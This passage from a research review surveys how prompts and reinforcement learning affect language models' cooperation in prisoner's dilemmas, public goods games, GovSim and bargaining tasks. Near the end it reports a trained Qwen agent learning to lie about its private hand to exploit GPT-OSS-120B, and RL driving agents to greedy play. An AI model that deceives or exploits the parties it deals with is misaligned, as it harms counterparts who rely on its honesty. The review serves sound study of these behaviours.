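Jung and colleagues began the prompt with a one-sentence reminder that the best choice for one round may not bring the best result for the whole game. The reminder doesn't mention cooperation or the partner. They tried it on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a non-reasoning model. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four scripted partners, with and without the reminder.

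The table shows the gap between how much the models cooperate with generous partners and with extortionate ones, and how much their cooperation drops after a partner exploits them. The last two rows are averages for each group of models without the reminder.

| | Gap | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B with the reminder | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
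| Llama-3.1-8B with the reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Average of three reasoning models | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Average of two ordinary models | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Qwen3's gap widened by 0.27. Jung and colleagues' summary table makes the effect look almost twice as large because it compares Qwen3's 0.80 with the average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models. One of those three, Olmo-3-7B-Think, had a gap of 0.02 and never received the reminder. In the same table, the drop after exploitation appears to rise from 0.49 to 0.91, but Qwen3's own figure hardly moved. The reminder also appears to make the ordinary models slightly worse, from −0.03 to −0.10, but Llama's own score barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. The first four rows are the better ones to cite for this result.

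Jung and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. A cooperation rate for one game lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. With 100 games against each type of partner, the standard error of each rate is at most 0.05. The change in the gap combines four such rates, so its standard error is at most 0.10 and its 95% interval extends at most about 0.2 either way. The interval around the improvement of 0.27 therefore excludes zero even in the worst case, provided that the games are independent. Because there was no control sentence, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the advice itself.

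The improvement came mostly from games with generous partners. With the reminder, Qwen3's cooperation with them stayed high across the rounds, while its cooperation with extortionate partners collapsed quickly with or without it. Cooperating with the extortioners would also have raised its total score, so this behaviour does not quite follow the reminder. Qwen3 behaved more like a player who rewards fair treatment than one who maximises its total, which many deployers would prefer.

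Jung and colleagues also tried the reminder in groups of five copies of a model, where every pair played ten rounds and two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating. With the reminder, Qwen3 cooperated more often and more steadily, and its first defections came later. Llama's results changed less consistently. Qwen3's use of words such as "trust" and "mutual" also rose from 1.76 to 2.09 per 100 words, while its use of words such as "betray" and "exploit" rose from 1.49 to 1.55. Both changes are small, and a model that writes about trust may still defect.

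In their conclusion, Jung and colleagues describe the intervention as a reminder that present actions influence future reputations, but the sentence they tested does not mention reputation. Anyone who wants to reproduce the result should therefore copy the tested sentence rather than the description.

It is unclear how much the reminder would help larger models. Without such a reminder, the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in de Melo and colleagues' study distinguished between generous and extortionate partners about as sharply as Qwen3 did with it. The researchers fitted simple strategies to the models' moves. When the partner's reputation was good or unknown, all three models played tit-for-tat with extortionate partners and almost always cooperated unconditionally with generous ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in payoffs, length and prompts, but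 the one-round mistake may be mainly a problem of smaller models. A test of the reminder on a current frontier model would need a model that makes the mistake without it.

### Stating the chance of another round

A reminder leaves the model to work out why the future matters, but a prompt can also state the facts that make cooperation worthwhile. *The Memory Curse* (2026) uses a prompt that tells each player that the partner is the same every round, that the partner will see its move and may respond to it, and that there is a 99% chance of another round. The prompt then says that the player's goal is therefore to maximise its long-run total. These statements cover every premise of the threshold calculation, and 99% is far above the thresholds of one half and two thirds.

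Stating the facts isn't always enough to get models to cooperate. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave much the same information to seven families of small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared three stages of each family: the raw pretrained model, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the model trained further on preferences or rewards. In one game, each of three players could pay a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the other two. If the others stop giving for good after a defection, a selfish player does at least as well by cooperating when δ is at least c/2b. For the payoffs tested, that threshold lies between 0.42 and 0.91, so a selfish player should have cooperated in every version.

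When shown the last forty rounds, the pretrained models cooperated in about 54% of decisions and the fully trained ones in 9 to 12%, depending on the payoffs. Every repeated game included the same statement about the future, so these figures don't show how much the statement helped. But even when told that another round was nearly certain and that their goal was the long-run total, the fully trained models defected about nine times out of ten. Part of the problem is that these models tend to cooperate less when they see more past rounds, even when the prompt states a long horizon.

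The stated horizon had some effect on the models' choices. Liu and colleagues showed this in a separate test, giving different models identical records of past play and varying only whether the instructions described a final round or possible further rounds. This check is useful for anyone writing such a prompt, because it holds the partner's behaviour fixed and isolates the effect of the stated future.

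*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes another check, which compares two versions of a prisoner's dilemma. In one, the game continues after each round with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other, players know in advance that it will last 1, 2 or 4 rounds, which are the average lengths in the first version. A model that understands the repeated-game argument should cooperate more at 0.75 than in a game of exactly four rounds, because the end of the first is uncertain. If it cooperates equally in both, it is probably reacting only to the game's length.

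Larger models do seem to cooperate more in a real repeated game with a stated probability of another round. Tewolde and colleagues' models nearly always defected in one-shot games but cooperated far more when there was an 80% chance of another round. They mostly justified their decisions by self-interest, so they apparently identified cooperation as the selfish choice. Prompts about the long run are meant to produce this result.

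### Reputation and visible choices

Reputation can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate even with a stranger it will never meet again. For this to work, according to Tewolde and colleagues, players must see enough of each other's past behaviour and be likely to play again, possibly with someone else. A prompt can include a record of the partner's past behaviour or a notice that others will see what the model does.

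Jung and colleagues tested both in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. They gave the model a stranger's recent moves and a score between −5 and +5 that rose by one for each cooperation and fell by one for each defection. In half of the 1,000 trials, they included a notice that the model's choice would be recorded, change its own score in the same way, and be visible to future opponents. In the other half, they included a notice that the choice was anonymous.

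The reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the notice said their choice was public, compared with 3.9 points for the ordinary models. The stranger's score had a much larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53.2 points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the difference for ordinary models was 37.2 points.

The reasoning models generally cooperated more with strangers who had higher scores, which is odd if the models are purely selfish. In a private, single-round game, defecting always earns p + 1 points more than cooperating, so a selfish player should never cooperate and gains most by defecting on the most trustworthy strangers. There is a hint of this in the private trials, where the models sometimes defected more often on strangers with a score of +5 than on those with +4. The models seem either to have applied a norm that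 good behaviour deserves good behaviour or to have taken the score as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

The effect of visibility is also unclear. Every trial with a score had either the public or the private notice, so we can't tell whether the public notice raised cooperation or the private one lowered it. The public notice also awards a point for cooperating, which presents cooperation as the approved choice. The one-round prompt names the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the repeated version. In a third group of trials, which had no reputation information, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the ordinary ones 20%, but the set contained only ten such trials, so these rates are rough.

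A score that simply counts cooperation also makes the model exploitable. A player loses the same point for defecting on a known defector as for cheating an honest partner, so the easiest way to protect its score is to cooperate with everyone. Tewolde and colleagues explain that richer records, which also show whom a player was facing when it defected, can help in theory because they separate punishment from free-riding. A reputation system for agents should show why a player defected as well as how often.

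De Melo and colleagues studied reputation in longer games. Each model played the prisoner's dilemma as an investment game, choosing between a green and a blue project. Before the first round, the model read that a questionnaire had found its counterpart to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the counterpart. The researchers crossed these three reputations with the two kinds of scripted strategy and with a face that showed cooperative, competitive or neutral emotions after each round.

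The newer models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with counterparts of good reputation and 41.5% with those of bad reputation. For the older models, the figures were 58.5% and 33.4%. Reputation influenced the models less than the counterpart's actual strategy did, which is appropriate because the reputations were unrelated to how the counterparts played. Against a generous counterpart with a bad reputation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically defected in the first round and then quickly switched to cooperation. GPT-5.2 was more cautious. The emotional expressions had no significant overall effect on the newer models' choices, though they did affect Gemini 3. The older models cooperated 11 percentage points more with faces showing cooperative emotions than with faces showing competitive ones.

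Reputation had a more damaging effect on some open models. Gemma 4 and a thinking version of Qwen 3.5 cooperated little with counterparts of bad reputation, even when those counterparts played generously. A false or outdated reputation could prevent cooperation that the game would have supported. Any prompt that includes a counterpart's reputation is worth testing with an inaccurate one.

### Instructing the model to reciprocate

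The most direct approach is to tell the model which strategy to play. Piche and colleagues tried this with Qwen-2.5-7B. Their tit-for-tat prompt worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but similar prompts failed in two bargaining games where players divide items they value differently.

The bargaining prompts had to define cooperation as well as reciprocity. In the first game, cooperating meant asking for all of an item when the model valued it more than its partner did, none of it when the partner valued it more, and half when they valued it equally. Defecting meant asking for everything. The second game added messages, so cooperating also meant that the model was honest about its private information. In both games, the prompts instructed the model to cooperate in the first round and then copy its partner's previous move.

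Piche and colleagues don't trace the failure to a cause, but the prompts leave some judgments to the model. They define only full cooperation and full defection, so the model has to decide which label fits a partner who asks for seven of ten coins when it should ask for none. The players' values also change every round, so the model has to judge the partner's last move by the values from that round, not the current ones.

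Misjudgments lower both players' scores because tit-for-tat doesn't forgive them. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in the prisoner's dilemma, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in return, and they alternate between 5 and 0 points. Each then averages 2.5 points instead of 3 until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or push both into mutual defection. If mistakes are rare but keep occurring, the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes in the long run, and each player averages 2.25. A prompt for a more complicated game should probably include some forgiveness, such as an instruction to let an ambiguous move pass and retaliate only after a clear defection.

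Before relying on a reciprocity prompt in another task, a deployer can show the model past moves from that task and ask it to label each as cooperation or defection. If the model mislabels many of them, the instruction to reciprocate will fail even if the model follows it faithfully.

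## Prompts about others' welfare, norms and persona

Some prompts ask the model to care about the other players, follow a norm such as honesty, or act as a generous character. Unlike reminders about the long run, these prompts change what the model is supposed to value. They can work in a one-shot game because the reason to cooperate doesn't depend on what the partner does next.

### The welfare weight

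A single number, the welfare weight α, can describe how much a player cares about others. A player with this weight chooses the action that maximises

U_i = u_i + α × (the sum of u_j over all other players j)

where u_i is the player's own payoff. This α is unrelated to the α in the public goods formula above, which was the multiplier. From here on the multiplier is m. A weight of 0 is pure self-interest. A weight of 1 counts everyone's points equally, which is also what reinforcement learning on the group's summed rewards trains a model to do.

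In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who gives weight α to its partner's payoff values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 + 3α. It values defecting at 5, because defecting leaves the partner with nothing. Cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α, so an α of 1/4 is enough. Cooperation is therefore the best choice regardless of what the partner does only when α is at least 2/3.

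A player who gives the partner's payoff a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, the reverse of tit-for-tat. Defecting on a cooperator earns the player 2 extra points and lowers the partner's score by 3, whereas defecting on a defector earns 1 and lowers it by 4. A weak instruction to care about others could therefore in principle make a model reward the wrong partners. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 instead, the player cooperates with a cooperator above a weight of 2/5 and with a defector above 3/4, so a player with a weight in between cooperates only with cooperators.

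In general, the threshold for the welfare weight is (T − R)/(R − S) with a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) with a defector. The first threshold is also the smallest δ at which cooperating throughout with a tit-for-tat player earns at least as much as alternating between defection and cooperation. The two match because in both cases a defection gains the player T − R and causes a loss of R − S. The welfare weight makes the player count the partner's loss, while tit-for-tat imposes an equal loss on the player one round later.

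In a public goods game, each token contributed returns m/N to every one of the N players. The contributor loses 1 − m/N and the other N − 1 players gain m/N each, so contributing is best when

α ≥ (N − m) / (m(N − 1))

whatever the others contribute. The table applies these formulas to the games described so far.

| Game | Weight at which cooperating is always best |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
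| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3, 0 | 3/4 |
| Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma (partner receives double) | 1/2 |
| Li and Shirado's public goods game (four players, doubled pool) | 1/3 |
| Public goods game with seven players and a multiplier of 1.6 | 0.56 |

A prompt that made a model give others' welfare a weight of 0.4 would restore full contributions in Li and Shirado's public goods game but would not change the model's choices in their prisoner's dilemma. Success in one game is therefore weak evidence of success in another unless the thresholds are similar.

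Welfare prompts might suit reasoning models well because they don't require the model to look ahead. If Qwen3's one-round calculation in Jung and colleagues' games had also counted the partner's points, with weight α, it would have favoured cooperation whenever α was at least (1 + p)/(4 − p), where p is the partner's chance of cooperating. When p is one half, this threshold is about 0.43.

A weight on others' welfare high enough to make cooperation always the best choice also makes the player exploitable, because the player will cooperate even with a defector.

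### Instructions to care about others

Prompts seldom state a weight on the other player's payoff, though some early ones came close to doing so. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) describes an experiment in which Horton gave versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 one-line characters. One cared only about "the total payoff of both players", which is a weight of 1, and another only about its own payoff, which is a weight of 0. The models then made choices based on a study with people. In one of that study's choices, the decider could give up 100 units so that the recipient gained 400, which is worthwhile if the weight is at least 1/4. The newer versions of the model mostly chose as expected for their characters, but the instructions made no difference in the older ones.

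Phelps and Russell's prompts describe a kind of person and don't mention the payoffs. One altruistic character is "a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others", and one selfish character is a cunning strategist. Each type had three wordings, and a control group had neutral ones such as "You are a helpful assistant." They ran three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 through six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars. The partner always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, starting with either cooperation or defection. The models also played a one-shot dictator game, in which one player decides and the other has to accept the decision. They randomly varied the labels, the order of the options, the capitalisation, and whether the model explained its choices.

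| Character | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (0 to 1) | Cooperation in the dictator game (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The altruistic character raised cooperation over the control by 11 points in the repeated game and by 26 in the dictator game. A change in values should matter most in the dictator game, because the other player can do nothing in return.

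The altruists could also be exploited. In the newest of the three versions, they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner, and about as often with unconditional defectors as with unconditional cooperators. Over six rounds with a constant defector, a player who cooperates 75% of the time earns $4.50 on average and the partner earns $36, while a player who always defects earns $18. In the two older versions, the altruists reduced their cooperation with uncooperative partners, so the version that followed the role more faithfully was easier to exploit.

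The cooperative character was more careful, and cooperated more with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating than with one that opened by defecting. But it cooperated no less with a constant defector than with the tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting, and the control group behaved similarly. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and is not a reasoning model, so these results are a starting point for tests on newer models.

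### What if everyone did this?

A universalization prompt asks the model to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it is about to act. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, this means comparing just two outcomes, mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3 points, and mutual defection, which gives each 1. The comparison favours cooperation even for a player with a welfare weight of 0. A selfish player can object that its choice doesn't cause anyone else's, so the prompt works only if the model accepts that the universalization question is the right one to ask.

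*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tests language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the agents see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. A full lake can lose 50 tons and recover, so each agent can safely take 10 tons a month, or 120 over a 12-month run. Most models overfished, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%.

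The universalization hint is one sentence in the prompt, containing the sustainable catch as a number and a warning that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment with twelve models and three runs per condition.

| Model | Months survived without the hint | Months survived with the hint |
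|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The gains are large, but at least some of them probably come from the arithmetic in the hint rather than from a norm. Without the hint, every GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month, an equal share of the whole lake, which left no fish to reproduce. That looks more like a planning error than greed. GPT-4o kept the fish population alive without the hint but fished too little, and each agent caught only 71 tons of a possible 120. The hint raised that to 116 tons, which a prompt that made the model more considerate should not have done.

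*Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of coordination between language models, also uses GovSim but leaves out the hint because it would "hand the agent, from outside, the reasoning" that a coordination method should produce. A useful control would state the same fact without the appeal to everyone, for instance that the lake recovers fully from a total catch of 50 tons. If survival improved as much, the hint's benefit would come from the number rather than the norm.

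None of the twelve models in the retest was a reasoning model, and a later test of the hint on one is hard to find. A reasoning model could plausibly work out the sustainable catch unaided, in which case the hint would add only its moral content. These experiments don't show how much that content affects a model that already knows the arithmetic.

### Moral framing of the scenario

The story around a game can have as much effect as the hint. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishing game so that the agents share a house and must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Without any hint, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B lasted all 12 months in the trash version, compared with one and two months in the fishing version. The agents sometimes proposed taking turns, which they never did when fishing, and the researchers suspect that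 the models had learned the custom of rotating household chores.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) adds moral stakes to the story. In one version, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, rival AI companies decide whether to train on private user data, and in a third, makers of a household cleaner can switch to a cheaper formula that harms the environment. Nine models played each story as both a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, along with neutral versions of both. The partner either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the runs, an agent went bankrupt if its earnings fell below 20 in any month. The prompts set no goal and asked every model to think step by step, so the ordinary models also wrote a chain of thought.

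Cooperation rose in all nine models under moral framing. GPT-4o went from 20.1% to 68.1%, o3-mini from 20.1% to 46.9%, DeepSeek-R1 from 0.7% to 15.3% and Qwen3-235B from 0% to 7.9%. These averages combine two games, and the difference between the games is large. The table gives average cooperation in percent, without and with a moral story. In the public goods game, cooperation means the share of the endowment contributed.

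| Neutral / moral | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 33 / 16 | 7 / 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 30 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 / 13 | 3 / 33 |
| GPT-4o | 8 / 50 | 32 / 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 21 / 38 | 47 / 74 |

Moral framing increased the reasoning models' cooperation only in the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, R1's and Qwen3's cooperation rates stayed near zero and o3-mini's halved, though o3-mini's results varied so much across its five runs that the drop may be due to chance. R1's gain was also narrow, with three of its 24 combinations of game, story, partner and bankruptcy rule accounting for almost 80% of all its cooperation under moral framing. All three were public goods games with a cooperating partner.

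Moral framing can still increase cooperation in reasoning models. In the public goods game, R1's cooperation rose about as much as DeepSeek-V3's, and o3-mini's rose more than GPT-4o's. Backmann and colleagues suspect that the prisoner's dilemma draws less cooperation because it allows no partial contributions and because its prompt must state the option to defect, which may make defecting seem legitimate.

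The payoffs in this study make it a test of norms more than of concern for the partner. The public goods versions divide the pool equally without multiplying it, so contributing moves money from one player to the other without adding to the total. With m equal to 1, the formula gives a threshold weight of exactly 1. The threshold is also 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, because cheating an honest rival leaves the total unchanged. If 88 customers are available, two honest companies get 44 each, while a company that cheats an honest rival gets 66 and leaves the rival with 22. A model that cared about its partner almost as much as itself would therefore still cheat.

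The models that cooperated must therefore have responded to something outside the payoffs, such as a signed promise or harm to users and the environment. Most models cooperated more in the contract story, where only the partner could be hurt, than in the other two. Backmann and colleagues think the relationship may explain this, since the contract is between business partners and the other stories involve competitors. Older evidence supports this explanation. According to Phelps and Russell, Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 almost always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma described as a chat between friends, and almost never in the business settings.

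### The resilient-cooperator persona

Jung and colleagues based their persona on research finding that a few human players who keep cooperating can prevent a group from sliding into defection. The prompt tells the model to act as a "Resilient Cooperator" who preserves relationships over many rounds, cooperates with those who cooperate, and treats an occasional defection as a mistake. If the partner defects, the model may respond briefly, such as by defecting for one round, and should then try to restore cooperation. It should not defect at the end just because the game is finite. The paper's main text describes these agents as resisting retaliation, but the prompt allows some, so a replication would need the prompt's exact wording. The persona appeals to long-term considerations as well as character, and the test can't separate their effects.

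The test used the same groups of five copies as the test of the long-run reminder, and no agent knew who its partner was. None, two or all five of the agents had the persona. The agents without it were told only to maximise their own score. The table shows how much their cooperation rate changed when two of the other agents had the persona rather than none.

| Model | Change in cooperation of unprompted agents (percentage points) |
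|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | +11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B (ordinary) | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary) | −11.5 |

In the pooled results, cooperation rose 9 points among the reasoning models and fell 10 points among the ordinary models. Two of the three reasoning models account for nearly all of the rise. In the mixed society, unprompted agents play half of their matches against persona agents, so even an agent that simply reciprocated would cooperate more there. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the unprompted agents adopted a norm. The fall among the ordinary models is harder to explain, but they may have found that some partners would forgive them for defecting.

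The persona agents cooperated less in the mixed society than when all five agents had the persona, as an instruction to cooperate conditionally should produce. The difference ranged from 3.5 points for Qwen3 to 23.5 for Gemma. Jung and colleagues did not test the persona against their scripted extortionate partners, and its wording is fairly generous. An agent that followed its suggestion to defect for one round and then offer to cooperate again would score 5 points in ten rounds against a constant defector, which would score 30. Tit-for-tat would score 9 against the same opponent.

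The five models have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Comparable tests of a cooperative persona on a large reasoning model, with thinking switched on and off, are hard to find, as are tests of the universalization hint.

### Adopting the value or arguing around it

Counting cooperative words in the chain of thought doesn't show whether a model has adopted the value in the prompt. When all five agents had the persona, Qwen3 used about three times as many cooperative words as when none did, but it also used twice as many words about defection. The persona prompt contains "mutual", "betray" and "exploit", so the model may just have been repeating the prompt's words.

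The arithmetic in the chain of thought is more informative. If a model has adopted a concern for others, their payoffs should appear in its calculation and change the result. When GPT-4o played the head of an AI company, it decided to train on private data and gave "maximize potential profit" as its reason. The prompt had not given it that goal. The model inferred it from the role and put it ahead of the moral considerations in the story.

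The thresholds can be used to check this from the choices alone. If the prompt tells a model to count each other player's points at 0.4 of its own in a four-player public goods game, the model should contribute when the multiplier is 2 or 2.5, because 0.4 is above the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/5. It should not contribute when the multiplier is 1.6, because the threshold is then 1/2. A model that contributes at all three multipliers is probably reacting to the tone of the prompt, and one that contributes at none has kept its old goal.

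The evidence on rewording is limited. Backmann and colleagues tested three paraphrases of two scenarios on GPT-4o and R1, and cooperation changed by only 1.8 points on average. But with the original wording, both models cooperated fully in one scenario, and R1 almost never cooperated in the other. Only GPT-4o in the second scenario, at 75%, could have moved much in either direction. The paraphrases also kept the moral vocabulary, and one strengthened it by calling the data "ethically questionable". A better test would describe the same contract or the same harm in neutral words, and would use a setting where the model cooperates about half the time.

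An opposing goal can undo the effect. In the story about a shared refining plant, R1 contributed 88% of the required amount when its partner always contributed. Adding the bankruptcy rule cut that to 6%. The danger of bankruptcy was remote, at least in the one month for which Backmann and colleagues give figures. The two companies needed to contribute 93 and 78, and if both had paid in full, each would have ended the month with 85.5, far above the limit of 20.

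Phelps and Russell's altruists also faced a conflict, because the prompt told every character that the goal was to earn as much money as possible. It also told them to act consistently with their roles, which resolved the conflict in favor of altruism. None of these experiments varied the user's goal while holding the value prompt fixed. That comparison matters in practice, since a user whose agent negotiates for them may well write "get me the best deal" below a developer's instruction to be considerate. The objection by Tewolde and colleagues that such prompts depend on well-meaning users applies fully here, because a selfish user gains by deleting them.

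Exploitation should be measured separately for each model, since the same moral story made some reasoning models exploitable but not others. In the public goods version of the contract story, o3-mini reported its full earnings in every round to a partner who always reported zero. In a month when it earned 93, it would pay in 93 and get 46.5 back. R1 was fully honest with an honest partner but reported only about 9% of its earnings to the dishonest one. R1's behaviour would be the better one for a deployed agent if it had carried over to the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't.

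## Reinforcement learning with shared or moral rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so a user can't undo its effect by deleting a sentence from the prompt. The trainer supplies a reward that scores each game the model plays. What the model learns therefore depends on whose points the reward counts.

### GRPO in a repeated game

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. It was first used to train models on mathematics, where a model answers the same question several times. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) applies it to whole games. If a group contains several games and R_g is the reward for game g, the game's advantage is

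A_g = (R_g − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the text from games with a positive advantage more likely and the text from games with a negative advantage less likely. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One caps the size of each update, and the other is a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

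Games with several rounds are harder to train on than maths questions. The conversation gets longer every round, the partner may be changing too, and the reward has to punish bad deals as well as badly formatted answers, as *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out. Every round also has its own prompt, because the prompt includes everything that has happened so far. Sampling a fresh group of answers to each of these prompts would cost too much, so Piche and colleagues compare complete games instead:

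1. The trainer draws a set of random seeds. A seed fixes the luck in a game, such as the hands that the players receive.
2. Two copies of the model play K complete games from each seed. The games in a group then differ only because of what the players did.
3. For each player and each round t, the trainer adds up the points from that round to the end of the game, counting later rounds slightly less. This gives G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where γ is 0.9 or 0.96.
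4. It subtracts the average G_t of the other K − 1 games in the group, which gives the advantage for that round.
5. It makes every token that the player wrote in the round more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.
6. It repeats the process with the updated model.

The last round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates the effect of rewarding each player for its own points. Suppose a group has four games, one for each possible outcome.

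| Player's move | Partner's move | Player's points | Average of the other three games | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 1.33 | +3.67 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2.67 | −1.67 |

The two cooperative moves have a total advantage of −2 and the two defections a total of +2, so the update makes defection more likely. Training thus leads to the same result as Qwen3's one-round calculation, but without any reasoning.

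In earlier rounds, G_t includes later rewards, so retaliation can make defection score worse than cooperation, but only if it is strong. Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates now, q the chance that the player cooperates in the next round, and d the amount by which defecting now lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round. Defecting gains p + 1 points now and loses γd(4 − q) in the next round. With γ at 0.9, cooperation scores better only when d is above 0.48 if p and q are both 0.5, or above 0.68 if they are both 0.9. This ignores effects beyond the next round, which would lower the threshold if the partner kept retaliating.

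### Three games for testing the drift

Piche and colleagues train their models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They leave out the game's name and label the moves A and B because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other, but the full set is worth the same to both. The players simultaneously propose how many of each kind to take. If their proposals for a kind add up to ten or fewer, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets a share of the ten in proportion to their proposal.

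The third game, Trust-and-Split, has only ten coins but adds private information and messages. Each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both propose how many coins to take. The game uses the same sharing rule and reveals the hands and proposals before the next round.

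For example, suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors. They tell each other the truth, so both know the coins are worth more to Alice. If Alice asks for ten coins and Bob asks for none, she earns 100 points and he earns nothing. If both ask for ten, the proposals add up to 20 and each player gets five coins, which gives Alice 50 points and Bob 5. Bob gains 5 points by being greedy, and Alice loses 50. He comes out ahead by giving up those 5 points if Alice does the same for him when he has the winning hand. Over two rounds with one winning hand each, two cooperative players earn 100 points apiece, and two greedy players earn 55.

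The table gives each player's average points per round, derived from the rules. The cooperator in the last column always asks for the fair split.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Cooperator with a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the other |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 and 141.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 25 and 52.5 |

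### The drift to greedy play

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own points while playing copies of themselves. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first averaged more than mutual defection would give, then drifted towards mutual defection. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. Agents in Split No-Comm learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including items worth more to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

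The fixed number of rounds doesn't seem to be the cause, because Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length. Weak retaliation is a better explanation for some of the models. In Jung and colleagues' test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation, so a copy playing against it would have lost little by defecting. But Qwen3-8B, which Piche and colleagues also used, cooperated much less with partners who exploited it in that test. Either it behaved differently in the training games, or retaliation that strong doesn't last once both sides are learning.

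Greedy agents can also learn to cheat stronger models, at least when those models reason only briefly. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen-2.5-7B agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI reasoning model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking whether its partner was lying. In a single run, an agent trained against GPT-5 nano learned to exploit it after about 150 steps.

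Other parts of training besides rewards can also reduce cooperation. Liu and colleagues measured how much cooperation fell in seven families of models when the models could see forty past rounds instead of two. The rate fell by about 1 percentage point on average in the pretrained models, about 8 points in those fine-tuned on demonstrations, and 11 in those trained further on preferences or rewards. Most of the extra decline was therefore present before any reward training, so a trainer who begins with a fine-tuned model may be starting from a less cooperative one.

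### Rewarding the group's total

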